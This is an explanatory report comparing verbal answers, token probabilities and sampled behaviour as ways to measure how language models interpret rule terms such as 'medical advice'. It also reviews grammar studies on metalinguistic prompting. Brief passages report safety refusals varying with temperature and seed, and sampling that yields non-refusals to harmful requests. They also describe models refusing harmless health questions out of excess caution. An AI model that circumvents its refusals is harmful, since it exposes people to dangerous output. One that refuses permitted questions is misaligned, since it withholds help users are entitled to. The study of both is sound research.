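# Verbal answers, token probabilities and behaviour as measures of how a language model interprets a term

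## Three ways to measure what a model takes a term to mean

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the people who deploy one steer it largely in ordinary language. They write rules into a system prompt, a block of text that precedes whatever the user types. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reproduces lines from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The 1,700-word prompt includes an instruction to give concise responses to "very simple questions". No prompt can settle for every case which questions are very simple, and a rule such as "do not give medical advice" has the same problem. A diagnosis or a dose surely counts as medical advice, but advice about sunscreen, sleep or sore knees is harder to classify. In practice, the model's interpretation determines where the boundary lies, which may not be where the person who wrote the rule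 thought it was.

Researchers use three methods to find out what a model takes a term to cover. They can ask the model directly. They can read the probabilities it assigns to words and sentences, which a language model computes for everything it writes. Or they can send it requests and watch what it does. The results often disagree, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the term.

The following example recurs throughout, and all numbers attached to it are invented. A developer puts "do not give medical advice" into the system prompt, and a user asks, "how much water should I drink in a heatwave?" Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is a request for medical advice. The answer is common sense for most adults, but it becomes a medical matter if the user has heart failure and a fluid limit.

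### From probabilities to replies

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would write "the" about one time in three. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every token's score by the temperature, then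 converts the scores to probabilities. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally probable. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding.

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that predicts words well but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers add that tendency in two stages. In instruction tuning, they train the model on instructions paired with correct responses. In preference alignment, they show it an accepted and a rejected continuation of the same conversation and train it to produce the accepted one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks how to embezzle money, where the accepted reply is a refusal and the rejected one starts with fake expense reports. The probability that a finished chatbot refuses a request therefore depends on what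 developers rewarded as well as on what the model learned from the pretraining text about the words in the request. Training can also teach the model a particular wording for refusals.

### Four measurements of one rule

The three approaches yield four measurements, because "reading the probabilities" covers two different procedures.

The first way is to ask the model directly. The researcher shows it the rule and the request and asks, "Does this request fall under the rule?" The model's written answer, such as "No, this is general health information," is its stated interpretation. A prompt like this, which asks about language instead of simply using it, is called a metalinguistic prompt.

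Now the researcher asks the same question but looks at the probabilities for the first token of the answer. "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, which is the answer probability. "No" has 0.62, and the remaining 0.08 is spread over other first tokens such as "It" or "Probably".

For the string probability, the researcher removes the question, leaving only the rule and the user's request in the context, and computes the probability of each of two complete replies. The probability is 0.10 for "Sorry, I can't give medical advice. Please check with your doctor." and 0.02 for "Most adults do well on two to three litres a day in hot weather, and more if they are working outdoors or sweating heavily."

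The third measure is behavioural. The researcher sends the model the rule and the request 100 times at temperature 1 and counts the refusals. The model refuses 28 times and answers 72 times.

According to the written answer, then, the request falls outside the rule. The answer probability points the same way, but with considerable uncertainty. The pair of strings favours refusal five to one, while the replies favour answering by more than two to one. The model was the same in all four measurements, and a paper that reported only one of them could draw a confident conclusion from it.

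### Asking is one choice, reading out another

It is tempting to file the answer probability together with the string probabilities, as two looks inside the model, and to contrast both with the written answer. That runs two choices together. One is whether anyone asks the model a question about the rule. The other is whether the researcher takes the result from finished text or from the probabilities behind it. The choices are independent, so they make a grid:

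| | Result taken from text | Result taken from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gets a question about the rule** | Stated interpretation: "No, this is general health information" | Answer probability: "Yes" 0.30 |
| **Model gets the rule and the request only** | Behavioural measure: 28 refusals in 100 replies | String probability: refusal 0.10, helpful reply 0.02 |

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the distinction between the rows with a grammatical example. A direct measurement gives a model the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The alternative is to quote the fragment inside a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities. A model that performed this second task perfectly would show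 the same distribution both times, but a model may not, because it must now report on its own predictions as well as make them.

Measuring the probability of "Yes" still involves asking the model a question, and the effect of asking remains even though the probability is read from the output layer. In one of their prompts, Hu and Levy ask whether a sentence is a good sentence of English and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They class this as a metalinguistic prompt, and they found that such prompts tended to understate what the models encoded about grammar.

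The main advantage of measuring the answer's probability is that it shows how strongly the model favours that answer. A written "No" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. In the example, anyone who repeated the question with sampling switched on would get "Yes" about a third of the time, which a single written answer doesn't show. But the probability may shift when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, and it can diverge from the answer the model goes on to write, as experiments on legal texts show.

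Many commercial models also no longer provide token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, requests must leave out temperature and the log-probability fields whenever the model reasons before replying, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as its most intelligent model. Outside researchers can therefore collect only written answers and behaviour from Astra. An older Anthropic documentation page lists the log-probability field as ignored in the company's interface for OpenAI-style requests.

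Reasoning makes the probability of a string harder to measure, even for someone with full access. The model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the reply depends on that reasoning. The probability of a given reply is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, so it can't be computed in one pass through the network.

### Why two strings do not give a compliance rate

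Computing a compliance rate requires a definition of compliance. Suppose the developer meant the rule narrowly, so that the model should refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment and answer everything else. The water question then falls outside the rule, a helpful reply counts as compliant, and 72 of the 100 replies comply. If the developer meant the rule broadly, the same replies give a compliance rate of 28%. The standard changes the compliance rate but not the number of refusals. The rest of this report uses the narrow standard.

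The probability that the model complies is then the probability that it produces any compliant reply whatever:

$$P(\text{comply}) = \sum_{r \in C} P(r \mid \text{rule, request})$$

Here $C$ is the set of all compliant replies. Each reply ends with the end marker, so no two can occur at once and their probabilities can be added. The sentence about two to three litres contributes 0.02. Thousands of other replies give the same advice in glasses instead of litres, add a line about electrolytes, or use "about" in place of "most adults do well on". In this example, all compliant replies together total 0.70. Refusals vary less, because the model nearly always refuses in much the same words, and all refusals together total 0.30. The comparison of two strings therefore covered a third of the probability of refusal but only one thirty-fifth of the probability of compliance.

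Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, so when strings are compared one at a time, an idea with many wordings can score lower than an idea with few. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but the model assigns much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is also correct but isn't on the list. In another, GPT-3 correctly chooses "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but chooses "Canada" when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

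Length also distorts the comparison. As Holtzman and colleagues explain, the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The stock refusal above has about 15 tokens and the helpful reply about 26. If every token in both has probability 0.86, the refusal has a probability of 0.86 to the power 15, or 0.10, and the helpful reply 0.86 to the power 26, or 0.02. The eleven extra tokens can therefore produce the whole five-to-one preference for the refusal, even when the per-token probabilities are the same.

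One repair is to average the log-probability per token, which would give the two replies the same score. Another, proposed by Holtzman and colleagues, is to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in, so that the score measures how much the question raised the answer's probability. No single formula works well on every test. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues' correction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a passage, it scored 53.5%, while plain averaging scored 77.2%.

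In the running example, the division would take each reply's probability with the rule and divide it by its probability without the rule. If the stock refusal has probability 0.005 without the rule and the helpful reply 0.03, the rule multiplies the refusal's probability by twenty and cuts the helpful reply's by a third. These ratios are useful because they separate the rule's influence from the effects of a sentence's length or general oddity. They still aren't compliance rates, because each is a ratio rather than a probability and applies to only one sentence.

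Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, define the ideal score for an answer as the total probability of every string that means the same thing, though they note that the full list of such strings is rarely known. They also show that the missing strings cannot change the top answer if the probability left over from the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, so "whirlpool bath" would still win even if the remaining 0.10 all went to "puddle".

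By this test, competition between wordings cannot reverse the heatwave answer for "Yes" and "No", where the remainder is 0.08 and the gap is 0.32. It could reverse the answer for the two replies, where the remainder is 0.88 and the gap is 0.08, so that comparison is inconclusive. Asking has an advantage here, because a question that names its permitted answers pushes the probability onto them. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when instruction-tuned models were given the options and two worked examples in the prompt, surface form competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions. But naming the answers also brings back the problem of asking, and they found that showing the options sometimes lowered accuracy, notably for models trained only to predict text.

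Grammar researchers avoid much of this problem by using minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the feature under test. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" are equally long and share all but one word, so a difference in their probabilities is evidence of how the model handles subject-verb agreement. A refusal and a helpful reply share almost no wording, so a difference in their probabilities is harder to interpret.

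Sampling can estimate the total probability of the compliant replies without listing them. Each draw complies with exactly that probability, so the share of draws that comply is an estimate of it. If the true refusal probability is 0.30, the share of refusals in a batch of 100 replies has a standard error of between four and five percentage points, so either 28 or 35 refusals would be unremarkable. The behavioural measure therefore describes the same distribution as the string probabilities, but it estimates the total for a class of replies rather than giving the probability of a single reply.

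That holds at temperature 1, but the refusal rate changes at other temperatures. Suppose that "Sorry" opens nearly all refusals and has probability 0.28 as a first token, that other refusals share 0.02, and that helpful replies open in four ways with probabilities 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. If the opening settles what follows, the model refuses 30% of the time at temperature 1 and 39% at 0.5. Greedy decoding, which is temperature 0, always picks "Sorry" because it is the most likely first token, so the model refuses every time. Surface form competition therefore affects the behavioural measure too, and a researcher who sees 100% refusal at temperature 0 has learned little about what users get at temperature 1.

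Refusals in real models depend on such settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. A second model judged whether each reply refused, helped in part or carried out the request. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests did not get the same label all 20 times. For Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took requests that models refuse under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each. Under ordinary sampling, the share of these requests that got at least one coherent non-refusal grew with temperature.

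The count also depends on the judge, because judges can disagree about whether a reply such as "I can't give medical advice, but most people need two to three litres" is a refusal. Larsen had two judge models label the same replies. They agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62 after correcting for chance agreement. Switching judges raised the share of unstable requests for Llama from 27.3% to 32%.

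### Reading a rule and keeping it

Behaviour is what the developer cares about in the end, but it isn't conclusive evidence of how the model interprets the rule. A model can agree with the developer about exactly which cases the rule covers and still break it.

Sometimes the reason is inability. A model told to answer in exactly fifty words may explain the instruction perfectly, then write fifty-four. It has miscounted, which doesn't show that it takes "fifty" to mean fifty-four. Hu and Levy discuss a related gap using the linguistic distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker produces on a given occasion. They suggest that a model's string probabilities reflect its competence and its responses to prompts reflect its performance. They also cite the linguist Roni Katzir, who disputes that the distinction applies to models. He argues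 that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, since extra time or resources would not help it recover from an error as they would help a person.

Their proposal works better for grammar than for rules. The probability a model assigns to "Every child has studied" can indicate what it has learned about English. But the probability of "Sorry, I can't give medical advice" is the probability of an act, refusing, and anything that makes the model refuse too much or too little also affects that probability. Measuring it therefore reveals no more about the model's interpretation than counting replies does.

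The other reason is a competing aim. Developers train models to be both helpful and cautious, users plead for answers, and a system prompt may contain forty other instructions. A model can classify the water question as harmless and still refuse because training rewarded caution on any health topic. It can also classify a question about drug doses as medical advice and still answer because the user sounds desperate. OpenAI warns developers that unclear or conflicting guidance in a file of added instructions may cause GPT-6 Astra to pause and stop work early. An evaluator could score such a pause as a refusal, even though it results from the conflict and perhaps not from how the model interprets a term.

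Incoherent output can also be mistaken for a refusal. In Larsen's data, the models carried out the fewest harmful requests (3.0%) at temperature 1, but Larsen cautions that the high temperature may simply have made their text too garbled to be useful.

Unsteady behaviour is just as ambiguous. In Larsen's study of Llama, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category. 89.3% of them fell below the threshold for a stable decision, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. Larsen plausibly attributes this to the model's uncertainty about whether reproducing such text counts as harm. But the model could also draw a clear boundary and apply it inconsistently, and unstable decisions alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Larsen also assigned the categories by keyword, so they are rough.

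A single request cannot separate these possibilities. Two models might each refuse the water question 28 times in 100. Model A draws "medical advice" narrowly and puts the question outside it, but sometimes refuses from excess caution. Model B draws the term broadly and puts the question inside it, but usually answers anyway. Their string probabilities may also be identical. A question about how much ibuprofen a three-year-old can have falls under the rule on either reading. Model A might refuse that question 95 times in 100, and Model B about 30 times, as before. Behaviour starts to show where a model draws the line only when the model is tested on a range of cases, some clearly inside the term and some clearly outside. The pressure to answer also has to stay roughly constant across those cases, and a parent asking about a feverish child creates more of it than someone asking about a glass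 of water.

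## Grammar experiments in which asking understated what models encode

When a model's answers about a term like "medical advice" disagree with its probabilities or its behaviour, researchers have no agreed correct interpretation to check them against. Grammar is easier to check, because speakers of standard English agree that "Every child have studied" is a mistake. The claim that asking understates what a model encodes comes from grammar experiments in 2023 and 2024, on models that developers have long since replaced.

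The experiments grew out of a dispute among linguists. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) report in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that some scholars maintain that language models don't really learn language, and that even if they did, this would not inform the study of human learning. Sceptics often based their arguments on models' answers to prompts. Katzir, for example, asked ChatGPT to compare the well-formedness of two English sentences and concluded that such models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Hu and Levy objected that such a prompt also tests whether the model can report on its own predictions. The first version of their paper was titled *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*.

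### One archer, four measurements

Hu and Levy tested six models. Three were Flan-T5 models with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on instructions. The other three were OpenAI's text-curie-001, which is essentially a plain text predictor, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had extra training. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models.

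In one of their items, a model has to finish "The archer released the", and the candidates are "arrow" and "interview". Under the direct method the model gets those four words and nothing else, and Hu and Levy compare the probabilities of the two candidates as the next word. They also set the same comparison as a task, in three ways:

- The simple question asks which word is most likely to come next, names both candidates and then gives the fragment.
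- The instruction follows the same order but opens by telling the model that it is a helpful writing assistant.
- The complex question quotes the fragment first, asks about it afterwards and ends with "Answer:".

A model could get the simple question right just by continuing the fragment, without using the question. This doesn't work for the complex question, because the fragment no longer comes right before the word the model has to predict.

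For each of four tasks, Hu and Levy calculated the item-by-item correlation between each model's preferences under a prompt and its directly measured preferences. The table gives these correlations averaged over the six models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Task | Items | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple factual sentences, 222 news items | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
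| Choose the likelier of two words | 395 pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 pairs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Say which of two sentences is better | the same 735 pairs | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Agreement generally falls as the task and the prompt move away from plain next-word prediction, but the averages combine models with very different results. When the prompt showed both sentences, the correlations for the smallest Flan-T5 model were between −0.32 and −0.23, and those for text-curie-001 were between −0.20 and about zero. The correlations for the other four models were all between 0.39 and 0.49. The two models that handled the question worst therefore account for much of the low average in the bottom row.

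A weak correlation also doesn't mean that the methods gave different results about which sentence was preferred. Both could show a preference for the grammatical sentence in every pair and still correlate weakly, if the pairs with the largest preference under one method had only a slight preference under the other.

Accuracy is the better test of understatement, and the direct method nearly always did best by that measure. It counted a model as correct when the model gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. Hu and Levy also asked about each sentence separately, compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and averaged the success rates on good and bad sentences. A model that gives "Yes" the higher probability for every sentence scores 50% this way, however well it can tell the two kinds apart. When they put both sentences into one prompt, accuracy rose for every model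 that performed above chance. So asking about sentences one at a time accounted for part of the models' apparent ignorance.

There were exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best under the instruction. The complex question worked relatively well for the largest Flan-T5 model on the same task, and for both davinci models when they chose between two words. In a small Mandarin follow-up, text-davinci-003 scored about 0.6 on sentence comparison by direct measurement and about 0.8 under the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may be poor at scoring a Chinese sentence without context, and that the Chinese wording of the prompt helps it. If so, string probabilities can also understate what a model encodes.

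The direct method also differed slightly between models. Flan-T5 learned to fill gaps in text rather than to write sentences from left to right, so Hu and Levy approximated a sentence's probability by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

### Failing at grammar or failing at the question

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) ran a larger question-and-answer test in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight grammatical phenomena. They asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", ten times for each sentence. Of the 2,400 answers, 57.2% were right. None of the three models did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

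The models erred mostly by answering "yes" too often. Of all answers, 74.7% were "yes", and for text-davinci-003 the share was 89.1%. Half the sentences were grammatical, so the overall figures imply that the models accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. They distinguished the two groups weakly, and a strong bias towards "yes" hid much of the distinction. A researcher who had tested text-davinci-003 only on grammatical sentences would have thought it nearly perfect. Similarly, a model that says every request falls under "medical advice" will look like an excellent judge if it is tested only on requests that do.

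Dentella and colleagues also treated unstable answers as evidence against the models. They argued that a model's judgments should be at least as stable as a person's, because models don't tire or lose concentration. They estimated an 18% to 26% chance that an answer would differ from the previous answer to the same question. But they ran the models on default settings, which presumably included sampling. This weakens their argument, because sampling can change the answer even when the model's probabilities stay the same. If "Yes" has a fixed probability of 0.87, two successive sampled answers will differ about 23% of the time.

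Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in the same journal with *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They rebuilt the sentences as minimal pairs and checked how often a model gave the grammatical version the higher probability. They also compared the size of the probability difference with how often people had accepted the sentence in the original experiment. They concluded that the models do well on these constructions and broadly agree with people.

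Both sides' data may be correct, because the models could prefer the right sentence in a pair and still fail when asked about one sentence alone. They disagree about which result counts as knowing grammar. Dentella and colleagues can fairly point out that they gave 80 native speakers the same question, and that people answered it more accurately and consistently than the models. Their study tested whether a model can recognise a bad sentence as bad. A comparison within a pair doesn't test this, because the researcher has already made sure that exactly one of the two is bad.

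They went further, arguing that if accuracy or stability is missing, the belief that models have human-like competence in language should be reconsidered. But a tendency to answer yes is a poor reason to think that a model has failed to learn, say, how verbs agree with nouns. The minimal pairs are better evidence for that narrower claim.

### The extra work in a question

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the gap with an idea from child psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they understand. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties that come from the test rather than from the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, presenting a sum as a story about apples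 adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

A metalinguistic prompt adds several steps, because the model has to interpret the question, arrive at its prediction for the quoted text, and produce that prediction after the question instead of after the text. If these steps cause the gap, it should be larger in weaker models, just as added steps hinder younger children more. Hu and Frank tested this on 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, none fine-tuned. For grammar they used 650 minimal pairs from a standard set, plus the pairs built from the Dentella sentences. They asked which sentence was "more grammatically correct", presenting each pair in both orders, and compared the answers with the string probabilities.

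Direct measurement generally gave higher accuracy than asking, and the gap shrank as models grew. The evidence that it shrank was clear for word prediction (p = 0.005) but weak for grammar (p = 0.046). Two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, showed little sign of a shrinking gap in grammar because they answered the question at close to chance at every size tested.

Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. Its word predictions, measured directly, became good early and then levelled off, while its answers to the question about the next word kept improving. For much of its training, the model could predict words that it couldn't yet report when asked. This is probably the clearest evidence for the explanation, because it removes differences between model families.

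The reasoning is still somewhat circular. Hu and Frank admit that they define task demands informally, and they judged demands to be low where a test resembled the model's training objective or narrowed the possible answers. A model trained only to predict the next word naturally does best when tested on next-word prediction. None of the 13 models had instruction tuning, so part of the gap may reflect a lack of practice at answering questions. Hu and Frank used only one wording per task, although the earlier experiments had found a similar pattern with three wordings.

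Other tests impose such demands too. Hu and Frank gave models number puzzles and compared the answer each model wrote with its preference among a fixed list of options. The models scored lower when writing an answer than when choosing one, and again the gap was smaller in larger models. A behavioural measure can therefore also understate what a model encodes, because a model may rank the right answer above a particular wrong one and still seldom write it. For metalinguistic prompts, the shrinking gap suggests that asking might work as well as measuring probabilities in more capable models, and later experiments found cases in which it did.

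### Whether a model has competence apart from its behaviour

Katzir objects that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. If so, prompting cannot understate what the model encodes, because there is no separate competence for its answers to fall short of.

Hu and Levy take him to be arguing from how the network computes. Its architecture, weights and the preceding text together determine the probabilities for the next word, and the network computes those probabilities every time it runs, so it can't temporarily perform below its ability.

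They reply that a model answering a question may be unable to use the information in its string probabilities, and point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes worked examples or when they write out their reasoning first. In this sense at least, the extra resources that Katzir thinks useless do help. This part of the reply is stronger now that the leading models routinely reason at length.

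The premise about computation is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. "The keys to the cabinet" and a question that quotes "The keys to the cabinet" are different inputs, and a fixed function can give the right verb for one and the wrong verb for the other. Attributing the wrong answer to a lack of competence doesn't establish whether the model lacks the ability to make verbs agree with nouns or the ability to answer questions about sentences.

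Katzir is still right that string probabilities are outputs of the network, just as answers are, and that nothing in the mathematics marks them as the model's real knowledge. Hu and Levy later put the point more carefully. In their first version, they wrote that the distinction between competence and performance appears to be at odds with the critics of language models. In the published version, they say only that if anyone draws the distinction for models, string probabilities are a natural place to locate competence. That choice needs a separate justification for each subject it is applied to, and there is a good one for grammar.

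### From grammar to rule terms

The argument from the grammar experiments has four premises.

1. Training text mostly obeys the rules of grammar, so a model that learns to predict it will tend to give ungrammatical sentences lower probability than their grammatical counterparts.
2. A minimal pair holds nearly everything except the grammar constant, so the difference in probability shows which sentence the model treats as grammatical.
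3. Answering a question about the pair takes further skills, such as understanding the question and turning a preference into "Yes" or "1".
4. Some models prefer the right sentence and still answer the question wrongly.

A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the distinction. Hu and Levy claim little more than this, and they say they don't reject prompting in general.

The premise about further skills also applies beyond grammar. A model asked whether a request counts as medical advice also has to understand the question and turn its preference into an answer. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, in *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, found the same gap with words for social relations, which are much closer to rule terms than verb endings are. A typical item has the contexts "Aalok and Ben like each other" and "Aalok and Ben hate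 each other", and the targets "Aalok and Ben are friends" and "Aalok and Ben are enemies". They tested five models on 175 such items, giving them the same instructions as people.

The models scored between 72% and 83% when measured by the probability of the target after each context. When Ivanova and colleagues asked which context made more sense, the models scored between 49% and 53%, which is no better than guessing. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 gave 50% or 51% for four of the models and 64% for the fifth. MPT-7B chose the first context in 346 of 350 questions, so its answers are almost no evidence of what it encodes about friends and enemies, yet its probabilities for the same material were right 79% of the time. Ivanova and colleagues expect that careful rewording would improve the answers drastically, so the size of the gap is partly due to their decision to use the human instructions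 unchanged.

So the warning about wrong answers does apply to how models interpret terms. If a model answers that a question about ibuprofen for a toddler isn't a request for medical advice, it may have misread the question or may tend to answer no. The evaluator shouldn't yet conclude that the model interprets "medical advice" too narrowly.

The standard that exposed the wrong answers doesn't carry over so easily. Even in grammar, the raw probability of a sentence is no guide to whether it is grammatical. Futrell (2026) gives the example of "Snails died the old", to which the small model GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2 to the power −49, compared with about 2 to the power −55 for "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are much more common. Plausibility and the limits of human memory and attention also affect how likely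 a sentence is. Comparing minimal pairs cancels most of these effects. GPT-2 gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of the same sentence with "key", and since the two differ by a single letter, subject-verb agreement is the obvious explanation.

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences tests grammar on the premise that training text obeys the rule, and no similar premise holds for "harmful". A harmful request breaks no rule of English, so there is no general reason for a text predictor to give it a lower probability than a harmless one. For example, "How do I stop my neighbour's dog barking?" and "How do I stop my neighbour's dog breathing?" differ by one word, and only the second is harmful. The first is surely more probable, but its probability reflects how common barking is as a problem. "How do I stop my neighbour's dog levitating?" is also harmless,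 yet it is presumably less probable than either because dogs don't levitate.

The researcher could include the term itself in the text and compare the probabilities of "This is medical advice" and "This is not medical advice" after a reply about drinking water. But on the web, the disclaimer "this is not medical advice" often appears above advice that is plainly medical. A model that had learned this pattern well would favour the disclaimer most strongly in the cases where the term applies.

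Ivanova and colleagues' design avoids some of this by holding the target fixed and changing only the context. Suppose the target is "Answering would be giving medical advice", and its probability is 0.0002 after "A healthy man asks how much water to drink in a heatwave" and 0.0008 after the same sentence with "A heart patient" in place of "A healthy man". The oddity of the target affects both probabilities, so it cancels out when they are compared. The fourfold ratio is fair evidence that the model connects the heart condition with the term.

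The ratio would be four whether both requests fell inside the term, both fell outside it, or only one fell inside, so it is not evidence of where the model draws the line. This doesn't matter in grammar experiments, because the researcher already knows which sentence is good and which is bad, and only has to check whether the model ranks them correctly. But the developer who wrote "do not give medical advice" needs to know how the model will handle the healthy man's question, and a ranking doesn't show that. With a metalinguistic prompt, the developer can at least ask for a verdict. Hu and Levy say that prompting is well suited to questions that are hard to translate into probabilities.

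It is also hard to establish that an answer about a rule term *understates* anything. Researchers could identify understatement in the grammar experiments because linguists and native speakers supplied the right answers. Nobody can supply one for the water question unless the developer has written down what the term covers, and then the model's answer may reflect that definition instead of the model's own reading of the words. Without an agreed answer, a researcher who finds that two measures disagree cannot tell which one falls short.

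Behaviour over many cases might serve the same purpose here as minimal pairs do in grammar. Suppose a model labels every health question "general information" when asked, but refuses nearly all requests for drug doses and answers nearly all questions about water, sleep and sunscreen. The model evidently draws some distinction that is missing from its labels, so asking understates what it encodes, as in the grammar experiments. The researcher would still have to show that the distinction is between medical advice and everything else, and that the model isn't, for example, just refusing whenever a drug is named.

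## Larger models, for which asking can do as well or better

The gap between asking and measuring probabilities shrank with size in the 13 models Hu and Frank tested, but none was instruction-tuned, so the results don't show what happens in a large model trained to answer questions. Other experiments included such models, and in some of these experiments asking gave more accurate results than measuring probabilities. They also showed that a model's answers and its probabilities can both be highly accurate but wrong on different sentences.

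### Where the answers overtake the probabilities

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. They used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard set of automatically generated pairs, and 378 that earlier researchers had collected from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each pair they computed two preference scores. The direct score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences:

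$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

If $S_1$ is the grammatical sentence, a positive score means that the model prefers it. The other score comes from a question. In a forced choice, the prompt shows both sentences, numbered, and asks the model to answer "1" or "2". Models often lean towards one number whatever the sentences are, so Song and colleagues asked twice, with the order swapped, and averaged:

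$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{“1”} \mid p_1)}{P(\text{“2”} \mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{“2”} \mid p_2)}{P(\text{“1”} \mid p_2)}\right]$$

Here $p_1$ is the prompt that lists $S_1$ first and $p_2$ the prompt that lists it second. Suppose a model gives "1" and "2" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when the grammatical sentence comes first, and 0.6 and 0.4 when it comes second. Its most likely answer is "1" both times, so it would be right once and wrong once. The score is about +0.5, because the bias towards "1" largely cancels and a preference for the grammatical sentence remains.

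Song and colleagues used eight prompts. Five were forced choices between two sentences, including one that asked which sentence "you, as a large language model" were more likely to produce. The other three asked about one sentence at a time, and the score was the difference between the results for the two sentences.

Every model did better than chance under both methods. Asking was more accurate than measuring probabilities for models with 70 billion parameters or more, and less accurate for smaller models. Converted into approximate accuracies, the regression that Song and colleagues fitted to the results gives 84% for probabilities and 76% for asking at 1.5 billion parameters, 85% and 89% at 70 billion, and 86% and 93% at 405 billion. Accuracy therefore improved with size mainly when models were asked. The fitted curves cross near 14 billion parameters, so 70 billion is a rough boundary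 at best.

Both methods can be highly accurate and still get different pairs wrong. Song and colleagues measured agreement between the methods with Cohen's kappa and found a value of about 0.25. Kappa is 0 when two methods agree only as often as expected by chance, given their overall success rates, and 1 when they always agree. If each method picked the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25. The answers would then be right on about two thirds of the pairs that the probabilities got wrong.

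### Whether an answer is a report on the model itself

If a model's answers were reports on its own probabilities, outsiders could learn a closed model's probabilities by asking it. Song and colleagues call the ability to give such reports introspection, and they spend most of their paper testing for it.

A model's answers may match its own probabilities better than another model's even if the model has no self-knowledge. Suppose model A's answers correlate at 0.30 with A's own direct scores and at 0.10 with those of model C (the numbers are invented). A and C may differ in size and may have learned from different text. Since A's answers and probabilities both depend on what A learned, they could resemble each other for that reason alone. Similarly, a Scot will usually predict another Scot's judgments about English better than a Texan's, which isn't evidence of introspection.

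The test therefore needs a model B that has learned almost exactly what A has. If A's answers also correlate at 0.30 with B's direct scores, A has no special access to its own probabilities. If the correlation with B is only 0.20, A's answers contain information about A that B's probabilities don't contain. OLMo 2 provides such near-copies because its developers trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models several times on the same data in different orders.

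Song and colleagues carried out the test in four steps:

1. They kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model gets right can't reveal anything specific to one model.
2. They correlated each model's answer scores with the direct scores of every model, including its own.
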